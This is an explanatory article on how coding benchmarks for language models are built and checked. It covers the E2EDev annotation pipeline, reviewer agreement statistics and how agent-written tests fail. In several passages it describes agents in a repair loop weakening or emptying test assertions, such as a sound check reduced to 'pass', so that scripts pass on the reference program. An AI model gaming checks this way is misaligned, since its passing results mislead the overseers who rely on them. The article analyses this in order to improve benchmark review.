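# Human review in the construction of coding benchmarks for language models: which errors agent pipelines miss

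## What a coding benchmark is made of, and how its labels go wrong

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. The model reads a description of a program, or of a change to an existing program, and writes the code. Its score is the share of tasks it solves. In an executable benchmark, automated tests of the code determine whether the model has solved a task, so nobody has to read each submission.

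People still have to write the tasks and tests, or at least check them, and that takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real open-source projects, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 existing problems to select 500, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. That is about 5,100 reviews, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers were involved. Writing tasks from scratch is slower still. For *E2EDev*, a benchmark of 46 small web applications, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first gave five annotators a week, a chatbot and ten projects each, and the annotators finished five each on average. The team then had agents, meaning language models that can read files, run commands and act on the results, do the drafting. Annotation and checking then took an average of 3.5 hours per project, with about 48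 cents of model use.

Savings of that size explain why benchmark builders have turned to agent pipelines, which are sequences of agents that draft, run and repair the parts of a benchmark. Human verification usually follows: people check the output and can correct or discard it. How much they catch matters outside research, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists deployment and safety decisions among the uses of benchmark scores.

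Grading errors can change a benchmark score substantially. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged success. Their starkest case was τ-bench, which tests airline customer service rather than coding. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. A program that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Grading errors that lower a score look like weakness in the model. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of software revival with coding agents, researchers found 28 defects in their own grading material and had first blamed the model for all but one of them.

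### The parts of a task

Suppose a benchmark builder wants to test whether a model can write the login page of a small website. The task has five parts.

The requirement describes what the software must do, and it is given to the model under test. Here it reads: when a registered user enters the right e-mail address and password and clicks "Log in", the site opens that user's dashboard; when the password is wrong, the page shows an error message and the user stays logged out.

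A test scenario describes in words one situation, one action and the expected result. For example, Ana has an account, she logs in with her email address and password, and her dashboard opens.

The test script carries out the scenario and returns pass or fail. It starts a browser, loads the page, fills in the two fields, clicks the button and checks that the dashboard is on the screen. Every model will lay out the page differently, so the script needs a fixed way to find the button. Liu and colleagues write identifiers into the requirement, such as "login-btn" for a login button, and the invented task can do the same.

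The reference solution is a program that the builder assumes is correct. In this case, it is the existing website the builder derived the task from. In SWE-bench, it is usually called the gold patch.

The last part is the environment, which consists of the operating system, the browser, the versions of the software libraries and a database that contains Ana's account. A mistake in the environment can make a correct program fail even when the tests are sound. OpenAI reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the Python version or on whether the machine ran Linux or Windows.

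Many scenarios follow a format from behaviour-driven development, a practice in which teams describe software by what its users can observe. "Given" lines set the starting state (Ana has an account and the login page is open), "When" lines state the action (she enters her details and clicks the button), and "Then" lines state the expected result (her dashboard opens). People who do not program can read and correct these scenarios. A tool such as Behave, which E2EDev uses, matches each line to a short Python function, called a step, and runs the steps in order. A unit test, by contrast, checks a single function or class in isolation.

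In a multiple-choice benchmark, the label is a stored answer, such as option C for question 12, and a reviewer who suspects an error can look at that question. The login task has no stored answer because there are endless ways to write a correct login page. Its label is the pass or fail verdict produced when the evaluation script runs on a particular program in a particular environment. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes correctness as emerging from the interaction of instruction, reference program, evaluation script and environment. The verdict can be wrong even if each of these parts looks reasonable when read alone.

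*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the acceptable set, which for a coding task contains every program that meets the requirement, from the set of programs that the tests let through. In a perfect benchmark the two sets are the same. A false rejection is a correct program that the tests fail, and a false acceptance is an incorrect program that they pass. False rejections lower the highest achievable score, so even a flawless model cannot reach 100%, while false acceptances raise scores by giving credit for incorrect programs.

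### Changing one part at a time

This example starts with a sound version of the login task, which has one scenario for the right password and one for a wrong password, and adds a single fault.

On the reference website, the login form is hidden until the visitor clicks a link named "Members", but the requirement doesn't mention this. The builder wrote the script with the reference website open, and the script clicks "Members" first. If a model puts the form directly on the page, it meets the requirement, but the script can't find the link and stops with an error. This is a hidden precondition, a condition that a feature depends on but the requirement does not state, and it causes false rejection. This term and "hallucinated test case", used below, come from an earlier version of *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Tu and colleagues suspect that such omissions happen because benchmark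 creators anchor on their own implementation, and choices they made long ago come to seem self-evident.

An agent might also draft a scenario in which the site locks the account after three wrong passwords. Many real websites do this, but neither the requirement nor the reference website includes it, so this is a hallucinated test case. It also causes false rejection, because a correct login page fails unless its author happened to add a lock.

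A good scenario for the wrong password can still have a worthless script. The line "Then the page shows an error message" needs a Python function that looks for the message. If the function contains only the statement `pass`, which does nothing, the step runs without raising an error and counts as passed, whatever is on the screen. A login page that silently reloads after a wrong password then passes the test, which is a false acceptance.

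A test can also be over-strict, meaning that it enforces an implementation detail the task never specified, which leads to false rejection. For example, a script that searches for the exact words "Wrong password" fails a page that displays "Incorrect password".

An underspecified task can also cause a correct program to fail. Suppose the tests close the browser, open it again and check that Ana is still logged in. The builder may well have wanted this sensible feature, but the requirement does not mention it and a model could not reasonably infer it, so a program that meets the requirement as written fails. In both cases the tests enforce something that is absent from the requirement, and reviewers can disagree about which name fits. The repair is a fair guide to which one to use. For the error message, the builder should loosen the test, and for the remembered login, the builder should add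 a sentence to the requirement. By the same reasoning, a hidden precondition is a special case of underspecification, in which the missing sentence states the conditions under which the feature works.

Finally, suppose we delete the scenario for the wrong password. This leaves a low-coverage test, one that checks too little, so incomplete or wrong programs pass. A login page that opens Ana's dashboard for anyone who types her address, with any password, now passes every test, despite having one of the worst faults a login page can have. Accepting a wrong program in this way is called false acceptance.

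Low coverage is common even in tests that people wrote and many others have relied on. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used a coding agent to write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. The new tests exposed 589 buggy submissions by human programmers that the official tests had accepted.

Tests that models write seem to err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct solutions. Chen and colleagues asked language models to write test suites for short Python functions, then ran the suites on solutions known to be correct. The suites accepted only 19 to 42% of them, mostly because the models had invented requirements that were not in the specification. The models wrote these suites in one attempt without reasoning beforehand, which is a weak way to use a model. Allowing reasoning helped one of Anthropic's Opus models but not GPT-5.1. *Veritas*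 (2026) reports a similar pattern for full coding agents, which wrote graders for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In their ordinary configurations, the agents produced graders that accepted 30 to 42% of the reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as a rejection. The same graders did much better on a submission that does nothing, rejecting it on 64 to 94% of the tasks. *Veritas* found that false acceptance was the larger problem in the benchmark's official graders. A reviewer of agent-drafted tests should probably expect too many demands more often than too few, though two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

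Over-strict tests are also easier to spot than missing ones, because a reviewer can see an over-strict test in the code but has to think of a missing test unprompted. Chen and colleagues measured a similar difference in answer keys, using models as the reviewers. The models noticed wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

### Running the tests on the reference solution

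The usual automatic check on a new task is to run its tests on the reference solution. The builder assumes this solution is correct, so if it fails, something is broken. A computer can check each task in the benchmark in seconds. Zhu and colleagues recommend a version of this check in which an automatic solver shows that the task works as configured. An agent pipeline can also use the check as feedback, rewriting a script until the reference solution passes.

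The check greatly reduces false rejection. When Chen and colleagues discarded every model-written test suite that rejected a known-correct program, the false rejection rate fell from between 58 and 92% to 5% or less, but only 5 to 39% of the suites remained. For the weakest model, 43% of the remaining suites were vacuous, and they passed because a suite that checks nothing never rejects a correct program.

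A successful run shows that the tests and the reference agree, but not that either matches the requirement. In the login task, five of the six faults pass this check. The hidden precondition, the over-strict test and the underspecified task pass because the reference website has a "Members" link, displays the words "Wrong password" and remembers Ana after she closes the browser. The empty step passes because it asserts nothing, and the low-coverage test passes because the reference handles the right password correctly. Only the hallucinated lock makes the reference fail, and even that fault can go undetected if an agent told to make the script pass removes the assertion about the lock, leaving an empty step.

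Expected results copied from the reference program are a good test of other programs, provided that the reference is right. Chen and colleagues used such results to repair the suites that had failed their check, replacing each wrong expected value with whatever the reference returned. This multiplied the number of usable suites by between 3.3 and 10.6, and the repaired suites still caught 94% of wrong solutions, because the models had chosen revealing inputs and had only miscalculated the outputs. Copied values can't reveal an error in the reference, however, because they are its own output. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* is right in this sense that "expectations copied from the implementation test nothing", and it prescribes a test with results that someone has worked out by hand.

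Builders can also run the tests on programs that should fail. The simplest is an empty program, which would have exposed the flaw in the τ-bench grader. It would not expose the low coverage of the login test, because an empty page has no form to fill in and so fails that test. Only a login page with a specific defect, such as ignoring the password, would reveal the gap, and someone has to think of that defect before they can write the page.

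### Measuring agreement among reviewers

What the automatic checks leave over goes to people, and people disagree. The usual measure of their agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. It applies when several reviewers sort the same items into categories, and it corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

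The observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose three reviewers judge ten test scenarios as sound or faulty. They all call five sound and two faulty, and they split two to one for "sound" on the other three. A unanimous scenario scores 1, and a split scenario scores 1/3 because one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees. The observed agreement is therefore (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.8. Of the 30 individual judgements, 21 are "sound" and 9 are "faulty", so the chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

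Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the reviewers had also called the two faulty scenarios sound, the observed agreement would still be 0.8, but 27 of the 30 judgements would be "sound". The chance agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would fall to −0.11. On a popular scale, values between 0.61 and 0.80 count as "substantial", but its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs, and kappa also depends on the number of categories.

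Kappa also does not measure whether the reviewers are right. If all three know the reference website well, they will click "Members" without thinking and approve the scenario with the hidden precondition, and their unanimity will raise the observed agreement.

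## E2EDev: requirements and test scenarios drafted by agents and corrected by experts

E2EDev tests whether a model can build a complete web application from a written description. Liu and colleagues took its 46 applications from public projects on GitHub, including calculators, form managers and games like tic-tac-toe. Each application has between 2 and 11 requirements, and each requirement has between one and seven tests, for a total of 244 requirements and 703 tests. Although the requirements are detailed, averaging 64 words, the best combination the team tried, the GPT-Engineer framework running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, fully satisfied only about 54% of them. The other 46% would include any requirement that the model met but whose tests wrongly rejected a correct page.

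E2EDev began with existing programs, and agents derived requirements and tests from their source code. This reverses ordinary software development, where someone decides what a program should do before anyone writes it. Much of what went wrong follows from this reversal, because source code shows what a program does, but only partly what a user sees or what the developer intended.

### From source code to test scenarios

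The team calls its procedure the Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Annotation Framework (HITL-MAA). All its agents run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

GPT-4o first labelled the interactive elements in the projects' HTML and JavaScript files with identifiers such as "submit-button", so that a test could find the same button on differently built pages. It was instructed to make no other changes to the code. Human reviewers then checked that the 46 projects still worked and found no problems.

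Next, a Code Analyzer agent lists the elements on the page and the functions that respond when a user clicks or types. A Requirement Extractor agent uses this analysis and the source code to write requirements. Each requirement must state the context, the user's action and the system's response. For a playable piano, one requirement is that when the user clicks a visible key, the page plays the matching sound file and highlights the key for 150 milliseconds. People then open the application in a browser, try the feature and correct the requirement where it differs from what they see.

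For each validated requirement, a Test Case Generator agent rereads the source code and drafts several scenarios, which must cover normal use, edge cases and errors such as invalid input. Five software testing experts correct these scenarios, delete bad ones and add new ones. The requirement is then revised once more to fit the validated tests, and another agent writes the scripts.

### A button that appears only on small screens

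In the October 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that the drafted requirements often left out hidden preconditions. They briefly mention one example, a set of navigation buttons that appear only at smaller screen sizes. They also published the agents' instructions, so readers can reconstruct how such an error would spread. Suppose a website shows a row of links on a laptop and replaces it with a "Menu" button on a phone.

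The HTML file always contains the button, and the JavaScript file contains the function that opens the menu. The condition is usually in a stylesheet, a separate file that controls appearance, where a rule hides the button in windows wider than, for example, 768 pixels. The Code Analyzer has instructions for HTML and JavaScript but none for stylesheets, so it accurately reports a button and a function that responds to a click. The Requirement Extractor also receives source code and is instructed to give the condition under which each feature works. But the analysis doesn't mention window width, so the Extractor writes, "When the user clicks the Menu button, the page shows the navigation links."

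The Test Case Generator turns this into a scenario: "Given the page is open, when the user clicks the Menu button, then the navigation links appear." The scenario reads well, but it can't be carried out on a laptop because there is no button to click. It is invalid because its "Given" line omits the state that its "When" line requires.

The omission in the requirement also affects the test script. The one script that Liu and colleagues print in full opens Chrome, maximises the window and waits up to ten seconds for an element to become clickable. A script in the same style would fail even on the reference website, because the Menu button is hidden in a maximised window. An agent that has to make the script pass could shrink the window. That would fix the script, but the requirement would still not mention small screens, so a model that designed its page for a laptop may fail because of how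 the page behaves on a phone. The agent could also trigger the click with a line of JavaScript, which works on invisible buttons too. The script would then pass on the reference website, but also on a page whose Menu button visitors can never see. With either change, the script would run without errors but give misleading results.

A reviewer finds the problem much earlier by using the application than by reading its code. After reading the drafted requirement, the reviewer opens the site on a laptop, looks for the button and finds that it is missing. To find the same fault in the code, the reviewer would have to connect a line in the HTML file with a rule in the stylesheet, without any reason to look for such a rule.

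The result of the check depends on the width of the reviewer's browser window. A reviewer with a narrow window would see the button, click it and approve the requirement, while one with a wide window might decide that the agent had invented the button, and delete a real feature. The published protocol includes trying the application in a browser but doesn't specify a window size. Trying each requirement at two widths would take little time and catch both mistakes.

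### Missing scenarios, invented scenarios and the correction rates

Agents that work from source code also leave gaps in the tests. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function, submitForm(), that may handle several types of invalid input internally. If the code does not make the differences clear, the agent may not write a scenario for each type. A person using the browser who leaves a field empty, and then types a malformed e-mail address, sees two different error messages and knows that there are two cases to test. Using the browser therefore helps reviewers notice missing tests, which are the hardest errors to find by reading alone. The testing experts added such missing interactions.

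The experts also removed hallucinated test cases. Liu and colleagues do not describe any, but one possible cause is the Test Case Generator's instructions, which require normal, edge and error scenarios for every requirement. Some requirements, such as responding to a click on a piano key, have hardly any error cases, so an agent that must produce an invalid input is likely to make something up. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by making the error category optional and checking whether the experts delete fewer hallucinated cases.

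In total, reviewers corrected about 20% of the requirements and nearly 50% of the test cases. For the finished benchmark, those shares would be roughly 50 requirements and 350 test cases. The actual number of corrections will differ somewhat because reviewers also discarded and added items.

Experts corrected half of the items, but many of those items were not wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the high correction rate to vague wording, which persisted even when they prompted the agent to be detailed. They say it did not come from conflicts between test cases and requirements. For example, a calculator scenario that ends with "Then the display updates correctly" contradicts nothing, but the agent that writes the script has to decide which element is the display and what number it should show. A reviewer might change the line to "Then the element 'result' shows 8", which keeps the intended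 behaviour and makes the script much easier to write.

Vague wording is arguably the least harmful error a reviewer could find, since fixing it mostly makes the next agent's work easier. A hidden precondition or a hallucinated test case can change a model's score, but Liu and colleagues do not count either. They also do not report how many scenarios the experts added. The correction rates therefore show how much editing GPT-4o's drafts needed, but not how many grading errors the editing prevented. If nearly all the edits concerned wording, the experts prevented far fewer grading errors than the rates suggest.

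### Four annotators and a Gold Checker

Human review began with project selection. Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for web projects with more than 500 stars and shortlisted 158. A project qualified if it ran without major errors in Chrome, its components behaved as expected when someone tried them, and a person could evaluate it in about five minutes.

Five annotators first applied these criteria independently to ten projects, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote the ambiguous criteria and tried again, and kappa rose to 0.83. Ten projects are too few for a precise estimate, but so large a rise after one revision suggests that unclear criteria had caused much of the disagreement. In the main round, all five annotators judged a random tenth of the projects, about 16, with a kappa of 0.79. They divided the rest among themselves, so only one person judged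 most of the projects. Of all the projects, 46 qualified.

Requirements and test cases went through a stricter procedure. Four annotators checked each item, and a fifth, the most senior, acted as the "Gold Checker". The annotators checked requirements by using the application in a browser and test cases by following the written steps by hand. They corrected any errors and passed their versions to the Gold Checker, who scored each one 0 or 1 for equivalence, completeness and correctness. Once kappa exceeded 0.7 on all three criteria, the Gold Checker wrote the final version or discarded the item. Otherwise, the annotators received feedback and did the work again. New test cases started with a score of 0 on every criterion and went back to all the annotators for reconsideration.

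A kappa threshold of 0.7 is demanding when most items are sound. If 95% of the marks are 1, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the observed agreement has to exceed 97% before kappa passes 0.7. It is unclear whose agreement the team measured, since Fleiss' kappa needs several raters and there was one Gold Checker. Presumably the annotators' own marks counted, as they do in the rules for new test cases. Repeated feedback from a senior colleague also makes the later rounds less independent than the first, so some of the agreement may reflect annotators learning what the Gold Checker wanted.

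The reviewers whom the paper calls experts were, according to its ethics statement, unpaid master's and doctoral students in computer science from the team's own institutions. The team preferred students who had taken courses in software testing or development. These reviewers could probably tell whether a menu opens, but they may be less practised than professional testers at thinking of the unusual input that breaks a form.

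The team later recruited five outside experts to help check the result. They and the original five independently reviewed a random sample of 100 finished test cases and reached a kappa of 0.81. Liu and colleagues conclude that this confirms the dataset's high quality. However, half of the reviewers had built the dataset, and kappa measures agreement between reviewers rather than the correctness of the test cases. The share of the 100 cases that the reviewers found faulty would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

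Assuming that the team calculated kappa from the 0 and 1 marks in its protocol, the reported value implies that at least nine of the ten reviewers marked the same finished test case as failing a criterion. With ten reviewers and two possible marks, kappa cannot exceed 1 − (10/9) × 0.2, or about 0.78, unless at least one case draws objections from nine or more of them, and the reported value is higher. If all ten had marked all 100 cases as sound, kappa would have been undefined, because chance agreement would have been 1 and the formula would have divided by zero. The kappa does not show how many cases nine or more reviewers rejected.

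### When a program's behaviour becomes the requirement

The piano requirement specifies that the highlight on a key must disappear after 150 milliseconds. A developer probably chose that number without much thought when writing the JavaScript, and 200 milliseconds would have worked just as well. The agents copied the number from the code into the requirement, so every model must reproduce it.

Bugs can enter a benchmark by the same route. For example, a page that splits a restaurant bill might cut off extra decimals when it should round them. Three people sharing a bill of $20 should pay $6.67 each, but the page shows $6.66. The drafted requirement is only that the page shows each person's share to two decimal places. The Test Case Generator has instructions to match the expected outcome to the behaviour that the JavaScript logic defines, so it writes "Then the page shows 6.66". An annotator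 who follows the steps in the browser will see 6.66 and approve the test unless they do the division independently.

Liu and colleagues describe the standard for this review both as verifying requirements against "the actual system behavior" and as ensuring faithfulness to the project's "intended functionality". These standards conflict when a program has a bug, as the bill splitter does. A reviewer who compares its requirement with what the browser shows is applying the first standard, which preserves the bug. Project selection gives some protection, because annotators had already tried each component and looked, for instance, for correct results from calculators. However, a five-minute trial would be less likely to catch a missing cent in a split bill than a broken button.

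Experiments on test generation suggest that the risk is real. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in code from 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the faulty code and wrote tests for it, revising each test until it passed and covered the changed lines, for up to six rounds. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

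Between 8 and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, enforced the fault by passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% exposed the fault by passing on the correct code and failing on the faulty code, and most of the remaining tests gave the same result on both versions. In one case the planted fault made an ordinary default call in SciPy raise an error, and the model wrote a test asserting that the call must raise an error.

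The few tests that exposed a fault had failed on the code the model was given. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for analysis, but a tool that accepts only passing tests would have discarded them. E2EDev also requires its tests to pass on the reference website, but scripts that keep failing go to a person, who might notice that the website is at fault. The percentages do not carry over to E2EDev. In the experiment, each case started with a known fault, the model received no separate requirement, and nobody reviewed the tests. The results show what tends to happen where a bug exists, but nobody has counted the bugs in E2EDev's 46 reference websites.

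Models are also poor at recognising a correct expectation when the code contradicts it. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models some Java code and an assertion (the line of a test that states the expected result) and asked whether the assertion was right. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model behind E2EDev, accepted 60% of correct assertions when it saw correct code and 47% when it saw code with a planted bug. The three other models also did worse with the bug present. On another set of tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% when Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables with labels like "test0" and "var0". E2EDev's descriptive identifiers may therefore have helped its agents infer what the developers intended.

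A natural remedy is to hide the program from the model when it writes the expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) took inputs that made a faulty program misbehave and asked a model for the expected results, giving it only a written description. In a pilot on ten real bugs, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write expected results from a requirement without seeing any code. Their answers matched the requirement more closely than the program, though ten bugs can show little more than that the approach is feasible. Models are commonly shown the program, however. Of the 20 methods that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed, 75% put the program under test into the prompt and 30% included a specification.

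Hiding the code from the Test Case Generator would only partly help E2EDev, because the requirements are also derived from that code. If the Requirement Extractor had detected that the bill splitter drops extra decimals, the requirement would already contain the error. The last revision of the requirement can also introduce the error, because once the annotators have approved "6.66", matching the requirement to the tests means adding "rounded down".

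That revision is reasonable because a model can only be expected to meet demands it has seen. A requirement that mentions rounding down or the 150 milliseconds gives every model the same chance to pass. An arbitrary instruction is also nearly as useful as a sensible one for measuring how closely models follow detailed instructions. If the odd behaviour is in the test but not the requirement, a page showing the correct $6.67 is wrongly rejected. The revision removes such mismatches, but the requirement is then no longer an independent check on the program, and comparing it with the test cannot reveal that both copied the same mistake.

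### How newer models derive tests from requirements

GPT-4o is an old model, so the correction rates for its drafts are a poor guide to how much editing a current agent's drafts would need. Nobody seems to have repeated E2EDev's construction with a newer model. The closest evidence comes from ReQ2Test-Bench, which Qi, Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026 in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*.

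ReQ2Test-Bench contains 5,086 Given-When-Then scenarios and their test code, all written by the developers of eight open-source projects. In their overview of related work, Qi and colleagues label E2EDev's material "synthetic" because a model drafted the requirements and tests, even though the underlying websites are real. In ReQ2Test-Bench, an agent receives a scenario, the names of the relevant functions and a copy of the project without the code that implements the behaviour, and must write the test code. This avoids the problem of the bill splitter, because the agent cannot copy what the program does.

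Qi and colleagues ran the finished tests on the complete program, and then on many copies that each contained one small planted fault. They counted a test as adequate if it passed on the intact program and caught every fault that the developers' own test caught. Eight combinations of agent and model attempted 2,051 of the scenarios:

| Agent and model | Tests that passed | Tests that were adequate |
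|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 35.9% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 31.3% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 28.3% |

These results are for high reasoning effort with the rest of the project's code visible. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but produced adequate tests only three percentage points more often.

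The standard is strict, since missing a single fault out of a hundred makes a test inadequate. The passing tests from Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught, on average, 91% of the faults that the developers' tests caught. But when Qi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95%, this combination still succeeded on only 53.9% of the scenarios. Of its inadequate tests, 78% executed at least one faulty line that the developers' test caught, but passed anyway because they did not check the result closely enough.

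In a sample of 200 inadequate tests, between 90 and 99% of the failures for each of the five combinations involved an ambiguous starting state or an expected outcome that the developers had not spelled out in the scenario. On one project, the scenarios named a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' tests compared the whole response. Agents wrote 320 passing tests for those scenarios, of which nine were adequate. E2EDev's reviewers had to fix similar problems by adding missing preconditions to requirements and clarifying vague descriptions in test cases. Experienced developers left gaps in ReQ2Test-Bench much like those an agent left in E2EDev, so part of the difficulty lies in describing software in words.

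In 120 of the 200 cases, the agent had the missing information in its own copy of the project, for example in a file of test data, but did not use it. In most of the others, the information appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark withholds from the agent.

ReQ2Test-Bench offers evidence on how much code to show an agent that writes tests. When Qi and colleagues hid all of the project's program code instead of only the part under test, the share of passing tests fell by 2.5 to 9.1 points for the combinations with high reasoning effort, while the share of adequate tests fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. Reading the surrounding code mainly helped agents write tests that run. A benchmark builder could therefore base the expected results on the requirement alone and show the code only to the agent that writes the script. ReQ2Test-Bench cannot substitute for E2EDev's correction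 rates, because its agents write test code for existing scenarios, whereas E2EDev's agents also wrote the scenarios, and because it excludes every scenario that needs a browser.

One of the researchers also clarified 17 scenarios with unstated outcomes by adding, in ordinary language and without naming any code, what the developers' tests checked. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the comparison, wrote adequate tests for two of these scenarios before the change and 14 after it.

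## E2EDev: executable scripts, and what a passing run does not show

Once the experts have settled a scenario, the third stage of E2EDev's pipeline turns it into an executable script. The experts check every requirement and scenario, but they see a script only if the agents fail to make it run.

### The repair loop

An agent called the Test Automation Engineer receives the website's source code, the revised requirement and one scenario. It writes a Python function for each line of the scenario, using Selenium, a library that controls a web browser. Its instructions forbid changes to the wording of the steps, because Behave finds the right function by matching text. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the script then goes through this procedure:

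1. In a dry run, Behave looks for a function to match every line of the scenario but does not run any of them. If a function is missing or the file contains a syntax error, an agent corrects the script and tries again, up to a limit of three rounds. Scripts took 1.47 rounds on average.
2. In a full run, Behave opens the reference website in a browser and carries out the steps. If one fails, an agent extracts the failed step and the error message from the log, and another agent rewrites the code inside the functions. The limit is six rounds, and the average was 4.62.
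3. If the script still fails when it reaches the limit, a person finishes it. This happened in about 20% of cases, or roughly 140 of the 703 tests.

If the average of 4.62 includes the scripts that reached the limit, the others took about 4.3 rounds on average, since (4.62 − 0.2 × 6) / 0.8 ≈ 4.3. A typical script therefore failed three times before it passed, and an agent rewrote it after each failure. A rewrite can correct the script or weaken what it checks. The agent is told to preserve the intended behaviour, but no later step compares the new code with the scenario.

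The procedure did not require anyone to read roughly 560 of the scripts that entered the benchmark. The protocol lists human work on scripts only "as a fallback". This saves a lot of time, because the benchmark's scripts average 61 lines each, or about 43,000 lines in total. But it also directs reviewers to the less dangerous scripts, those that fail on the reference website. These can't distort a score because they never enter the benchmark in that state, whereas a script that passes without checking enough is included without any required review.

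### A piano that makes no sound

The script that Liu and colleagues print in full tests the playable piano. In the scenario, the user clicks the white key "a" on the open page. The system should then play the sound, and the key should gain the "active" class (a label in the page's code that highlights the key) and lose it after 150 milliseconds.

The function for "the system must play the sound" contains only the statement `pass`, so a silent piano passes this test as long as its keys light up correctly.

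The experts were right to approve the scenario, because clicking the key on the reference website does play a sound. An agent introduced the fault afterwards, when it turned an approved sentence into an empty function, so more careful review of the scenarios could not have prevented it.

The agent may have left the function empty because Selenium can click and read a page but has no simple command for detecting sound. The script could, for example, replace the browser's function for playing audio with one that records the file name, and then check that clicking "a" requests `a.wav`. But browsers offer more than one way to produce sound, so a script that checks only one would reject some correct pianos. Deciding how much freedom the requirement leaves is a good reason to involve a person.

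Neither automatic run can detect the empty step. According to Behave's specification, *runner.dry_run.feature*, a dry run fails only if a step is undefined, and it marks all other steps "untested". The piano's sound step has a function, so it counts as defined. The full run executes the function, but Behave, a Python counterpart of the older testing tool Cucumber, uses the same rule as Cucumber for passing a step. According to O'Reilly's *Returning Results*, an extract from a Cucumber handbook, a step passes "unless its step definition raises an exception". Behave's developers use a function containing only `pass` as their standard example of a step that passes.

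Behave has a safer way than `pass` to mark an unwritten step. Its placeholder raises an error and makes the scenario fail, as specified in Behave's *step.pending_steps.feature*. If the agent had left this placeholder in the piano script, the script would have failed every full run and reached a person. With `pass`, Behave finished without an error, and E2EDev's test runner is programmed to report "No Faults" whenever that happens.

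### The 150-millisecond highlight

Another weakness is that the highlight check's result depends on the computer's speed. The script clicks the key and checks that its classes include "active". It then waits 150 milliseconds and checks that "active" has gone, without measuring how long the highlight lasted.

Suppose the first reading comes 20 milliseconds after the highlight appears, and the second comes at 180 milliseconds, once the wait and a small delay have passed. The test then accepts any highlight that lasts between 20 and 180 milliseconds, including a 30-millisecond flash that a visitor might not notice. If a busy computer delays the first reading to 160 milliseconds, the test rejects a correct piano because its highlight has already gone. These delays are invented, but every computer will have some.

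The agent's instructions also call for a one-second pause after every click. With that pause, the test would have failed on the reference piano, because the highlight would have disappeared before the first reading. The printed script has no pause after the click, so the agent either did not follow the instruction or removed the pause after a failed run. If it removed the pause, the repair loop corrected a false rejection, which is the kind of fault it handles well.

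The loop handles unreliable tests less well because it accepts a script the first time it passes. If a script passes half the time and the rewrites don't improve it, it has a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) of passing at least once in six runs. Repeating the run after a pass would catch many of these scripts. For *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark for agents that write tests, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran every test three times on the reference program and removed those whose results changed.

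### Breaking the program on purpose

Anyone who read the piano script would probably notice the empty function. In a few seconds, a simple search of all 703 scripts could also list every "Then" step that contains only `pass`. The search would miss subtler cases, such as a function that checks whether the piano key still exists after the click. That function contains an assertion, but almost any implementation of the piano would pass it.

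Mutation testing finds both kinds of fault. The builder plants one fault in a copy of the reference program, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives, which means there is something the tests do not check. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. The copies with planted faults that Qi and colleagues used in ReQ2Test-Bench were mutants.

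The following table applies six invented mutants to the piano script, assuming the delays of the previous example:

| Change to the reference piano | Result of the script | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Keys make no sound | Pass | Survives |
| Every key plays the note for "s" | Pass | Survives |
| The highlight disappears after 50 milliseconds | Pass | Survives |
| The highlight disappears after 300 milliseconds | Fail | Killed |
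| The highlight never disappears | Fail | Killed |
| The highlight never appears | Fail | Killed |

The script passes on the intact piano, but its mutation score is 50%. Filling in the empty step would kill the first mutant, and also the second if the new code checked the file name.

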